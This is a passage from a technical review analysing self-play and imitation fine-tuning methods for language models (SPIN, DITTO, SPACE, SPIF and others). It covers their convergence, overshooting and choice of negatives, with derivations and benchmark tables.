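Foster and colleagues give the strongest theoretical reason for doubt. They construct small problems in which every imitation learner falls short of a deterministic expert by at least a constant times $T/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This bound holds even for a learner that can question the expert online, knows exactly how its actions change the situation, and can recover from mistakes with little loss. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss achieves this rate when the policy uses the same weights at every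 step, as a language model does. DITTO has less access to the expert than the learners in this theorem, so it cannot beat cloning across all such problems.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Foster and colleagues also describe problems in which being online helps a great deal. In one, the expert acts twice. The first action is so varied that imitating it takes very many demonstrations, but the second can correct any first action. DAgger can ignore the first action and learn the correction by asking the expert a few questions, while an offline learner has to learn the first action properly. This benefit, too, comes from the expert's answers in situations the learner reached, and DITTO and SPIN never obtain such answers.

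Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with their theory for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where longer tasks did not make cloning noticeably worse. The result for generated text was less clear, because a small transformer that had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences. They attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as the sequences grew, which their theory allows for.

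Swamy and colleagues start from the opposite observation, that online methods usually perform better in practice. They find this puzzling because a model can't create new information about people's preferences by sampling from itself. They also prove that learning a reward and then optimising a policy for it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if the optimisation is exact and the rewards and policies can represent the same set of functions.

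To test for the gap under controlled conditions, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline method was DPO on human preferences. For the online method, they trained a separate reward model on the same preferences, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. Both methods started from the same SFT model and took the same number of gradient steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when they used only part of the preference data.

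They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are best for some simple reward. If so, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training gained only about one point. It gained nothing when the score was the word overlap with a reference summary, which nobody can judge without knowing the reference. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, but this objection is weaker for the second test, because further offline training could still raise the overlap.

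This explanation offers little support for DITTO and SPIN. Their implicit reward is computed from the policy's own token probabilities, so learning the reward is as hard as learning to write. Swamy and colleagues found that such rewards predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than separate reward models did, and that adding DPO's reference model reduced accuracy further. Recognising a user's style may well be easier than writing in it, but a method would need a separate judge, such as GAD's discriminator, to benefit from that.

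### SFT as inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT can be seen as inferring a reward, so DITTO is not alone in inferring what the user wants. They start from IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the long-term value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. When the policy is also rewarded for staying random, the best policy satisfies $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. For a language model, $Q$ corresponds to the scores it gives each possible next token before normalising them.

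The reward for a token is $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$, its long-term value minus the value of the situation it leads to. IQ-Learn maximises the total reward of the demonstrations minus the value of the starting point:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0).$$

Replacing each $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)$ makes all the intermediate values cancel. The value after the last token is zero, so only $\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is left, which is the log-likelihood that SFT maximises. The proof assumes that later tokens count as much as earlier ones and that the reward has no additional penalty.

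The result is exact, but it only redescribes the SFT policy in terms of a reward for which that policy is already the best. It doesn't show that SFT learns more about the user than we thought. DITTO's link to inverse reinforcement learning can't by itself explain an advantage over SFT, because SFT has the same link.

Li and colleagues put the reward to use in a method called Dense-Path REINFORCE. They score each token by how much more probable it is under the finished SFT model than under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT, then train the model by reinforcement learning on its own samples. They used 100,000 demonstrations, with the same prompts in both stages. GPT-4o compared the results with the SFT model on three sets of instructions, and these are the average win rates:

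| Win rate against SFT (%) | SPIN | Dense-Path REINFORCE | Without the halfway checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.8 | 61.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8 | 57.4 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4 | 60.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.3 | 64.1 | 49.2 |

The last column uses the SFT model's log-probabilities alone as the reward. Every extra token lowers the total, so the model learns to write short replies and does worse than SFT. The middle column shows that training on samples can improve a model without new prompts or demonstrations. This result doesn't contradict the argument about information, since SFT may not fully use the information it has.

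### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, use a similar reward for whole replies, the log of the ratio of the SFT model's probability to the pretrained model's. This is the implicit reward of the SFT model with $\beta=1$. They keep this reward fixed and train the SFT model on its own samples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the reward can score any reply, they can also use prompts without demonstrations.

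In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the TULU-v2 collection of about 326,000 demonstrations, then ran PPO on prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The benchmarks covered instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and conversation. The average score was 29.96 after SFT and 32.43 after PPO. Extending SFT from two passes to six lowered the SFT average to 24.22, mostly because the mathematics score fell from 46.5 to 29.0.

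SFT did not have the extra prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from training on samples. Longer replies may also account for some of the gain. In the conversation test, the raw win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%.

Maximising the fixed reward can also push the model past the behaviour in the demonstrations. DITTO and SPIN reduce this risk by drawing new samples and comparing them with the demonstrations again. Suppose SFT has raised the share of informal emails from 20% to 50%, and PPO then maximises the fixed reward with a KL weight of 0.5 towards the SFT model. The best policy would write informally 94% of the time, although the user does so only 80% of the time. This happens because the reward reflects only the direction in which SFT moved the model, and the PPO step includes no comparison with the demonstrations.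 Zhang and colleagues used very low learning rates and only two passes, which probably kept the model far from that optimum.

They also ran one round of SPIN on all the TULU demonstrations. They write that it improved on SFT, but in their table its average is lower than SFT's, at 28.29. SPIN beat SFT in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, but did worse than SFT here and in the seven-text benchmark by Shaikh and colleagues. Mixed results are unsurprising, because SPIN begins as SFT and departs from it only through settings such as $\beta$, the number of steps per round and the age of the negatives.

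## Where the training converges, and when it does not

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics of alignment, describes SPIN as adversarial imitation that uses the model's own samples to recover a policy at the level of the demonstrations. This description rests on two theorems by Chen and colleagues. One shows that training can stop at the demonstrator's distribution, and the other gives an exact formula for each round. But by that formula, at the KL weight Chen and colleagues used for most of their experiments, a model that solved every round exactly would move further from the demonstrator each round.

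### The demonstrator as a resting point

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the loss $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, with a strictly negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's weights reproduces $p_E$ exactly. If the current model $\pi_t$ equals $p_E$, keeping it unchanged minimises the next round's loss for every $\beta$. Otherwise, for some $\beta$, a different model achieves a lower loss.

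The first half follows from symmetry. When $\pi_t=p_E$, the demonstration and the sample come from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the average loss unchanged. If $d$ is the difference between their implicit rewards, the average loss is therefore the average of $\tfrac12[\ell(d)+\ell(-d)]$. Because $\ell$ is convex, this is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss when the model stays at $\pi_t$.

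For the second half, Chen and colleagues look at what happens if the model jumps straight to $p_E$. At $\beta=0$ the loss is $\ell(0)$, and as $\beta$ increases from zero, the loss changes at the rate

$$\ell'(0)\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_E\|\pi_t)+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\|p_E)\big]<0.$$

For a small enough $\beta$, jumping to $p_E$ therefore gives a lower loss than staying put.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that staying at $p_E$ is the only minimum, and for some of the losses it allows, it isn't. With the linear loss $\ell(z)=1-z$, the average loss is 1 for every model once $\pi_t=p_E$, so the model can move away from $p_E$ without raising the loss. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, also averages 1 as long as no reward gap exceeds 1. The logistic loss, which Chen and colleagues chose, is strictly convex, so $p_E$ is the only minimum, because any model that gives two possible replies different implicit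 rewards has an average loss above $\ell(0)$.

At the start of a SPIN round with new samples, the gradient is $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient, so the round can leave the model unchanged only where SFT would too. This holds even if the model can't represent the demonstrator. SPIN and SFT therefore have the same stationary points, and any difference in where they end up comes from the path training takes or from stopping early.

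Training may never reach a resting point, even if it would stay there once it did. A ball balanced on top of a hill stays still, but a small nudge sends it rolling away. To find out whether SPIN returns to $p_E$ after a small error, we need to know how far it moves in each round.

### How each round changes the error

Theorem 5.4 gives that distance for the logistic loss. If training finds the global minimum of the round's loss, and the model can represent the resulting distribution, then

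$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This follows from the density-ratio result for the ideal reward, since the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ must equal $\log(p_E/\pi_t)$ up to a constant. Chen and colleagues point out that each round raises the probability of replies the model writes too rarely and lowers the probability of replies it writes too often. They conclude that the process naturally converges to $p_E$, but a round can change these probabilities too much, even though it moves them in the right direction.

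To see this, take logarithms and subtract $\log p_E$ from both sides:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{p_E}=\left(1-\frac1\beta\right)\log\frac{\pi_t}{p_E}+\text{constant}.$$

The log-ratio $\log(\pi_t/p_E)$ measures the model's error on each reply, and the constant only makes the probabilities sum to one, so each round multiplies the error by $1-1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, the error shrinks steadily. If it is between 0.5 and 1, the model overshoots each time but converges. If it is below 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the last. This derivation assumes unlimited data and a policy that can take any form.

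In the running example, the user writes an informal email 80% of the time, and the model starts at 20%. These are the model's shares of informal emails if it solves every round exactly:

| $\beta$ | Error multiplier | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 96% | 54% | 90% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 98% | 20% | 98% |
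| 0.1 | −9 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With $\beta=0.1$, only about four in a trillion emails are tidy after the first round. The second round overshoots in the opposite direction, nine times as far in log-odds, after which only about one email in $10^{97}$ is informal.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* proves convergence in the stable case. If $\beta\ge1$, each exact round multiplies $D_{\text{KL}}(p_E\|\pi_t)$ by at most $1-1/\beta$. In the example with $\beta=2$, the divergence falls from 0.83 to 0.19 in the first round, well below the guaranteed 0.42. The proof uses the concavity of $t^{1/\beta}$, which fails when $\beta<1$, so it doesn't cover the value that Chen and colleagues used in their first three rounds.

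### Why SPIN does not blow up in practice

Those three rounds used $\beta=0.1$, and the fourth used 5. The error multipliers are −9, −9, −9 and 0.8, so solving each round exactly would have multiplied the initial error by about −580. But the benchmark scores rose in every round, so training can't have followed the formula.

This is probably because each round stopped far short of its optimum. If training covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the change in log-ratio that the exact solution requires, the multiplier becomes $1-\eta/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, covering 10% of the change takes the model exactly to the demonstrator, and covering anything less than 20% still brings it closer. Two passes through the data at a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ could plausibly stay below 20%.

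The stopping point depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which appears in the theorem. Nothing in the loss stops the model from changing further once it matches the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ produces larger changes, and they recommend raising $\beta$ as the model approaches the target. Their switch to $\beta=5$ follows this advice, although according to the formula, an exact round at that setting would remove only a fifth of the remaining error.

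Finite data can also end a round early. In the theorem, the same reply sometimes wins and sometimes loses, and this balance determines the ideal reward. In the dataset, each prompt has only one demonstration and one or two samples, so few pairs contradict each other. Once the model has separated the pairs, their weights shrink and training nearly stops. When *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* reran SPIN, the size of the gradient started near $10^4$ and soon fell to about $10^{-4}$. By then the model had probably run out of pairs to learn from, which is different from reaching the theorem's optimum.

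Using a large $\beta$, such as 2, from the start makes overshooting less likely, but on long texts it could end each round almost immediately, before the model has changed much. With $\beta=2$, raising the log-probability of every token in a 300-token demonstration by 0.005 would give the demonstration an implicit reward of 3. If the sample's reward stayed at zero, the pair's weight would drop to about 0.05. With $\beta=0.1$, each token's log-probability would have to rise by 0.1 to have the same effect.

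The formula also assumes that all the negatives come from the current model, but after the first round, half of SPIN's came from the previous checkpoint. Even with $\beta=1$, these older samples would push the model past the target. In the example, the first exact round takes the model from 20% informal to 80%. Half of the next round's samples would come from the 20% model, so only half the negatives would be informal, and solving that round would take the model to 94%. The error would still die out, but over several rounds instead of one.

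Overshooting is easier to observe when the discriminator is a separate network. Ma and colleagues tracked how often GAD's discriminator scored the teacher's reply above a new one from the student. In one comparison, when the discriminator trained only on the newest samples, its accuracy fell below chance six times, meaning it scored the student's replies higher more often than not. When half of each batch came from recent earlier samples, this happened once.

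### A frozen reference stops just short of the user

DITTO keeps its reference model fixed, which changes both the point where training converges and the multiplier. The calculation below again assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted policy. It also assumes that every comparison ranks a demonstration above a sample from the newest model, so it leaves out the replay and inter-checkpoint comparisons that Shaikh and colleagues also used.

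If training solves a round exactly, the implicit reward measured from the frozen reference must equal the log-ratio of the demonstrator to the current model:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\log\frac{p_E}{\pi_t}+\text{constant}.$$

At a resting point, $\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_t$ are the same distribution. Solving for it gives

$$\pi_\infty\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;p_E^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

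This is a weighted geometric average of the reference and the user. It is the policy that minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|p_E)+\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so training would settle on a compromise between matching the user and staying near the reference. DITTO's $\beta$ of 0.05 gives the reference a weight of less than 5%. If the reference writes informally 20% of the time and the user 80%, training would settle at 77.8%.

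The reference has so little weight here that it makes little difference whether we use the model from before or after the brief SFT. If SFT had already raised the share of informal emails to 50%, the resting point would be 78.9%. But with only seven emails, $p_E$ would in effect be those seven texts, and a model at the resting point would reproduce them verbatim.

Exact rounds would not reach this resting point either. Subtracting the equation for $\pi_\infty$ from the one for a general round shows that each round multiplies the difference from $\pi_\infty$ by $-1/\beta$, which is −20 for DITTO. Raising $\beta$ above 1 would make exact rounds converge, but then the reference would have more weight than the user. With $\beta=2$, the model would settle at 39% informal emails. So with a frozen reference, exact rounds can't produce a model that is both stable and close to the user.

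Small steps with new samples avoid this problem. Write $a$ for the model's current share of informal emails, $p$ for the user's, and $R$ for the gap between the implicit rewards of an informal and a tidy email. Leaving out a factor of $\beta$, the push on the model's log-odds of writing informally is

$$p(1-a)\,\sigma(-R)-(1-p)\,a\,\sigma(R).$$

The push is 0.30 when the model starts at 20%, zero at 77.8% and −0.06 at 90%. It always falls as $a$ rises, so small enough steps lead to the resting point from either side. With any finite number of reply types, small steps also return the model to $\pi_\infty$ after a small deviation, at least when training can adjust each type's score separately.

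The two cases differ because a long round keeps comparing the user's emails with samples that no longer represent the model. DITTO falls between them, taking ten gradient steps per set of samples. If a round covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to its exact solution, the multiplier is $1-21\eta$, so the rounds converge as long as $\eta$ is below about 9.5%. Whether ten steps stay within that limit depends on the learning rate. The decline that Shaikh and colleagues saw after more than six rounds could be due to overshooting, but with only seven emails it could equally be due to overfitting.

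### Does SPIN's objective become vacuous?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, explain SPIN's instability differently. They argue that as the model improves, its samples become more like the demonstrations. In the extreme case where a sample equals its demonstration, the difference between their rewards is zero whatever the model's weights are. The loss is then constant, so every model minimises it and training can drift to any of them.

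The argument is correct for identical pairs, but a model can match the user's distribution without its samples matching the paired demonstrations. Suppose the user and the model both write informally 80% of the time. In 32% of pairs, one email is informal and the other is tidy, and each type is the preferred email in half of these pairs. If the implicit reward treats both types equally, the average loss is 0.693. If it scores informal emails higher by 1, the loss rises to 0.732. So the loss is still lower if the model does not change, as Jensen's inequality guarantees.

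The disagreement seems to come from how Wang and colleagues write SPIN's loss. They write it as the difference between two losses, $\ell(f(x,y))-\ell(f(x,y'))$, where $f$ is the implicit reward. When $y$ and $y'$ have the same distribution, the averages of the two terms cancel for every model, so this version is indeed vacuous at the target. Chen and colleagues instead apply the loss to the difference in rewards, $\ell(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))$, which is not equivalent for the logistic loss.

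SPIN can still be unstable near the target. The guarantee holds on average over all possible pairs, but a real round uses a finite set. Even if the model matches the demonstrator perfectly, it can lower the loss by learning chance differences between the demonstrations and samples in that set. With a small $\beta$, this can move it far from the target.

### How SPACE changes the loss

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, also called SPACE, classifies each reply separately instead of comparing two. Let $\mu$ be the number of samples per demonstration. The loss is

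$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPACE}}(\pi)=-\mathbb E_{y\sim p_E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)+\mu\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right]-\mu\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\frac{\mu\pi_t(y'\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x)+\mu\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that a reply came from the demonstrator, according to a classifier built from the new and old models. The second is the probability that it came from the old model. This is the noise-contrastive estimation that Goodfellow analysed, except that SPACE copies the model into the noise distribution after every round instead of every step.

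Wang and colleagues prove three theorems about this loss. The first gives its gradient. By their proof, a step of training moves the policy in the direction

$$\sum_y\frac{\mu\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)+\mu\pi_t(y\mid x)}\,\big[p_E(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

(The theorem as stated has $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi$ in the square brackets. The two are equal only at the start of a round.) The expression in brackets is zero when the current model matches the demonstrator, even if the samples came from a much worse model. In the earlier example, when the model reached the user's 80%, SPIN's push towards informality was still 84% as strong as at the start, whereas SPACE's would be zero.

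The second theorem shows that $p_E$ minimises the loss whatever checkpoint the samples came from, so one round of exact minimisation reaches the demonstrator. The third shows that a model that has reached $p_E$ stays there. Its proof replaces each sample with the demonstration, which is valid for this loss because its two terms are averaged separately. Wang and colleagues present the third theorem as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN has the same property by Theorem 5.2.

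The methods differ on the second theorem, but SPIN also has the property it describes if $\beta=1$. SPACE's classifier uses the log-ratio of the new model to the old without scaling it, which corresponds to $\beta=1$. SPACE's greater stability could therefore come from the scale of the reward, from scoring each reply separately, or from both. Comparing SPACE with SPIN at $\beta=1$ would help separate these explanations.

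### Five rounds of SPACE

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on the original pretrained Mistral 7B, without the SFT stage that came before SPIN in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, one sample for each, and two passes through the data per round. These are the average scores on ten benchmarks, with the school mathematics test GSM8K shown separately:

| | SPIN, average | SPACE, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
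|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.42 | 48.42 | 37.68 | 37.68 |
| After round 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 38.29 | 41.32 |
| After round 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 32.85 | 45.41 |
| After round 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 40.26 | 45.55 |
| After round 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 34.87 | 45.84 |
| After round 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 34.70 | 46.02 |

SPACE improves in every round, while SPIN peaks in the third and then falls back almost to where it started. SPIN's mathematics score also goes up and down for four rounds. Repeated overshooting might produce this pattern, although a benchmark score measures the distance between two distributions very indirectly.

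More than a quarter of SPACE's gain comes from one instruction-following test, on which its score rose from 23.6 to 35.9. Wang and colleagues also report that SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations beat SFT with 200,000. Their theorems don't explain this result, because SFT has the same target when data is unlimited, so the advantage must come from how the two methods learn from limited data.

A later rerun found a much smaller difference between SPACE and SPIN. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* trained three models for three rounds, averaging over five random seeds. These are the final averages on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense:

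| | SFT | SPIN | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 |

SPIN did not collapse in these runs. Its average rose in every round for the two smaller models and fell by 0.1 in the third round for the largest. The Mistral model in this test already followed instructions, which may have left less room for either method to improve it or make it worse. SPIN's instability therefore seems to depend on the starting model and the settings. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) proposes another variant, T-SPIN, to make training more stable.

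### Demonstrations can become less probable

Wang and colleagues also found that the gap between the rewards of demonstrations and samples widened during the first round of SPIN, as intended. But both rewards fell, and the gap widened because the samples' reward fell faster. By the end of the round, the model was less likely to write the demonstrations than at the start.

The loss can fall even when the demonstration becomes less probable, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Lowering the demonstration's reward by 2 and the sample's by 5 reduces the loss as much as raising the demonstration's by 3. Demonstrations and samples also share much of their wording, so an update that makes a sample less probable can do the same to its demonstration. When both become less probable, the probability they lose goes to other replies.

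The fall tells us something about convergence too. Averaged over the demonstrator's replies, the implicit reward in SPIN equals

$$\beta\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_E\|\pi_t)-D_{\text{KL}}(p_E\|\pi)\big].$$

If it is negative, the model is further from the demonstrator than when the round began, as measured by the divergence that SFT minimises. The fall was measured on the training demonstrations, so strictly it shows only that the model's SFT loss on that dataset went up.

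Overshooting can also lower the log-probability of the demonstrations. In the running example, the average log-probability of the user's emails rises until the model writes informally 80% of the time, then declines. It drops below its initial value once the informal share passes about 99.9%, because the user's occasional tidy emails have become extremely improbable. The published curves don't show how much of the fall comes from overshooting and how much from shared wording.

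Under SPACE, the demonstrations' reward rose. SPACE's loss has a separate term for the demonstrations, so the model can't reduce that term by making the samples even less probable. Still, a falling reward doesn't always mean worse replies. SPIN's average score rose slightly in the round where Wang and colleagues measured the drop in reward, and many good replies are not in the dataset.

### Convergence proofs for related methods

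Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, prove convergence without assuming that any round is solved exactly. They look for a reward whose best policy, with a KL penalty towards a frozen reference, makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Their algorithm, IRFT, draws new samples $T$ times and takes $K$ gradient steps after each draw. Under technical assumptions, the smallest expected squared gradient during training is at most of the order

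$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{TK}}+\frac1T.$$

A small gradient means the model is close to a stationary point, where further small steps would hardly improve the objective. The second term in the bound shrinks only with more draws, so the bound does not guarantee convergence for a single round, however many steps it has.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they prove convergence only to a stationary point and that "it is not clear what the policy converges to". For a language model whose weights define the policy directly, that point is a stationary point of SFT. The frozen reference drops out of the gradient in their theorem, and the model's own samples cancel on average, as in SPIN's first step, which leaves the SFT gradient.

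It doesn't cover the version they tested. There they put the difference between the two log-ratios through the logistic loss, as in DPO, which makes the reference matter again. With one draw of samples this version is the same as one round of SPIN, so they could test whether sampling more often helps. The table shows average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard for a small Pythia model and for the 7B model that Chen and colleagues started from:

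| Draws of samples | Total passes through the data | Pythia 1.4B | Mistral 7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| 1 | 2 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 5 | 2 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 2 | 4 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| 10 | 4 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 16 | 4 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

For the larger model, the most frequent sampling gave the lowest score at both training lengths. This fits the theory that newer negatives bring training closer to SFT, which had stopped improving this model. But the differences were less than one point, and the smaller model did not show this pattern.

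The newest general proof, in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treats the reward and the policy as players in a game. It bounds the duality gap, which is zero when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. After $K$ rounds, the gap is at most on the order of $R_{\max}^2/\sqrt K$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed. The theorem requires the linear loss and a $\beta$ that grows with $\sqrt K$.

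The convergence result applies to the average of all $K$ policies, but in practice people use the last one. In games like this, the players can keep circling an equilibrium even as their averages approach it. The paper leaves convergence of the last policy open in general, although its separate result for the logistic loss covers the last policy when $\beta\ge1$ and every round is exact.

Because the bound grows with $R_{\max}$, the paper proposes SPIF, a method with bounded rewards. It uses a squared loss to pull $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ towards 0.5 for demonstrations and −0.5 for samples, and adds a small penalty on the squared log-ratio. After three rounds, SPIF's average score was 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than SPACE's on the Mistral and Qwen3-4B models and 0.4 points higher on Qwen3-14B. In a six-round run on Qwen3-4B, SPIF's score levelled off after the third round.

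Bounding the reward does not by itself prevent overshooting. SPIF used $\beta=0.001$, so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a change of 500 in log-probability. With unlimited data, the earlier calculation applied to SPIF's loss near the target gives an error multiplier of about 0.5 with the extra penalty and −249 without it. Yet removing the penalty lowered scores by less than half a point on three of the four benchmarks and by 1.9 points on the fourth. Training without it must therefore have stopped well short of the exact solution, as SPIN's probably did.

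## Which samples to rank below the demonstrations

The reward that training learns depends on the negatives as well as the demonstrations. The ideal reward is $\log(p_E/q)$ plus a constant, where $q$ is the distribution of the negatives, so a new source of negatives changes the reward even if the user's emails stay the same. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, an exact round of training produces

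$$\pi_{\text{new}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p_E}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose training has taken the model in the running example from 20% informal emails, through a checkpoint at 60%, to the user's own 80%. This table shows how much higher an informal email would score than a tidy one, and what share of informal emails the next exact round would produce with $\beta=1$:

| Source of negatives | Informal negatives | Reward gap | Next model, current model as reference | Next model, initial model as reference |
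|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 60% | 0.98 | 91% | 40% |
| Initial model | 20% | 2.77 | 98% | 80% |
| Equal mixture of all three | 53% | 1.25 | 93% | 47% |

The next model matches the user only when the negatives come from the reference model. If the reference is the current model, negatives from older models contain fewer informal emails than the current model writes, so the next model writes them more often than the user does. If the reference is the initial model, negatives from newer models pull the next model back towards the initial one.

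Both methods break this rule from the second round on. Half of SPIN's negatives then come from a model older than its reference, and most of DITTO's come from a newer one. In practice, each round of training stops well short of the exact solution, so experiments are needed to measure how much the mismatch matters.

### Removing parts of DITTO

Shaikh and colleagues changed one part of DITTO at a time and repeated their benchmark on the CMCC authors, with GPT-4 as the judge:

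| Version of DITTO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 70.1 |
| No inter-checkpoint comparisons | 68.1 |
| No replay comparisons | 63.6 |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3 |
| Reference model replaced every round | 45.8 |

The five versions' win rates average 61%. They would average 50% if the versions had competed only with each other, so there must have been other opponents, presumably including the rival methods from the main benchmark.

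Drawing new samples during training raised DITTO's win rate by about 13 points. Without them, DITTO did about as well as plain SFT, which won 56.8% on the same authors in the main benchmark. Repetition may explain part of the difference. If the version without new samples drew ten samples per prompt, it had only 70 pairs for its 960 comparisons and trained on each pair about 14 times, compared with about three times in the complete method. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from the age of the samples and how much from their small number.

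Removing the replay comparisons lowered the score by 6.5 points. Shaikh and colleagues included them because comparisons with a single model's samples lower the probability of only those samples, which they expected to cause overfitting. With a frozen reference, replay also helps keep the model from returning to its earlier behavior, because an old pair regains weight if the model starts to write that way again.

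The two-point drop without inter-checkpoint comparisons could be chance, because DITTO's average over these authors had a standard error of 2.3 points in the main benchmark.

Replacing the reference model hurt results more than any change to the negatives. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that replacing it leads to overfitting. Replay may have made this worse, because the replayed samples came from models older than the new reference, and that mismatch causes the overshooting in the first table. Replacing the reference every round without replay would have tested whether replay contributed.

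All five versions used settings that the researchers had tuned for the complete method on one author from each collection, which probably favours the complete method. In that tuning, they tried drawing new samples every one, five or ten steps, and the best configuration used ten. One author per collection is weak evidence, but the result fits the earlier argument that constantly refreshing the negatives brings training close to SFT.

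### How many samples for each demonstration

Increasing the number of samples per demonstration from two to ten raised DITTO's win rate from roughly 58% to 70%, a relative improvement of 21%. It also made the results more even across authors. Beyond ten, the win rate levelled off while sampling time kept growing.

With two samples for each of seven prompts, four rounds produce only 56 pairs of a demonstration and a sample. If the number of steps stays the same, the model trains on each pair about 15 times, so accidental features of the samples matter more. If both samples for a prompt happen to mention the weather, the model learns to avoid mentioning it, even though the user doesn't object to it. Ten samples are less likely to share a feature by accident.

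With 50,000 demonstrations, extra samples are much less useful. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SPACE, using one, three or seven samples per demonstration. These are the average scores on their ten benchmarks, with the time that each round took on eight H100 GPUs:

| Samples per demonstration | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours of sampling per round | Hours of training per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
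| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 0.83 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 6.20 | 12.23 |

More samples helped in the first round, but the advantage was gone by the third. For similar computing time, extra rounds helped more than extra samples. Three rounds with one sample took about 12 hours and reached 51.83, while one round with three samples took about 11 hours and reached 51.25.

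The averages combine opposite effects on individual tests. After the first round, the instruction-following score was 36.1 with three samples and 27.0 with one. After the third round, the school mathematics score was 45.6 with one sample and about 41.4 with three or seven.

Longer training on the same samples also could not replace a new round. When Wang and colleagues trained on the first round's samples for several more passes, the scores levelled off below those of the second round, as they had for SPIN.

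DITTO and SPACE probably differ here because of the total number of samples. SPACE draws one sample for each UltraChat prompt, which gives 50,000 negatives per round, so accidental features of individual samples mostly cancel out. DITTO has only 70 negatives per round, even with ten samples per prompt.

### Training against all past models

In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves instead of to the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each answer the other's latest move will cycle forever. If they answer the average instead, each new move shifts that average less, and the frequency of each move approaches one third. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

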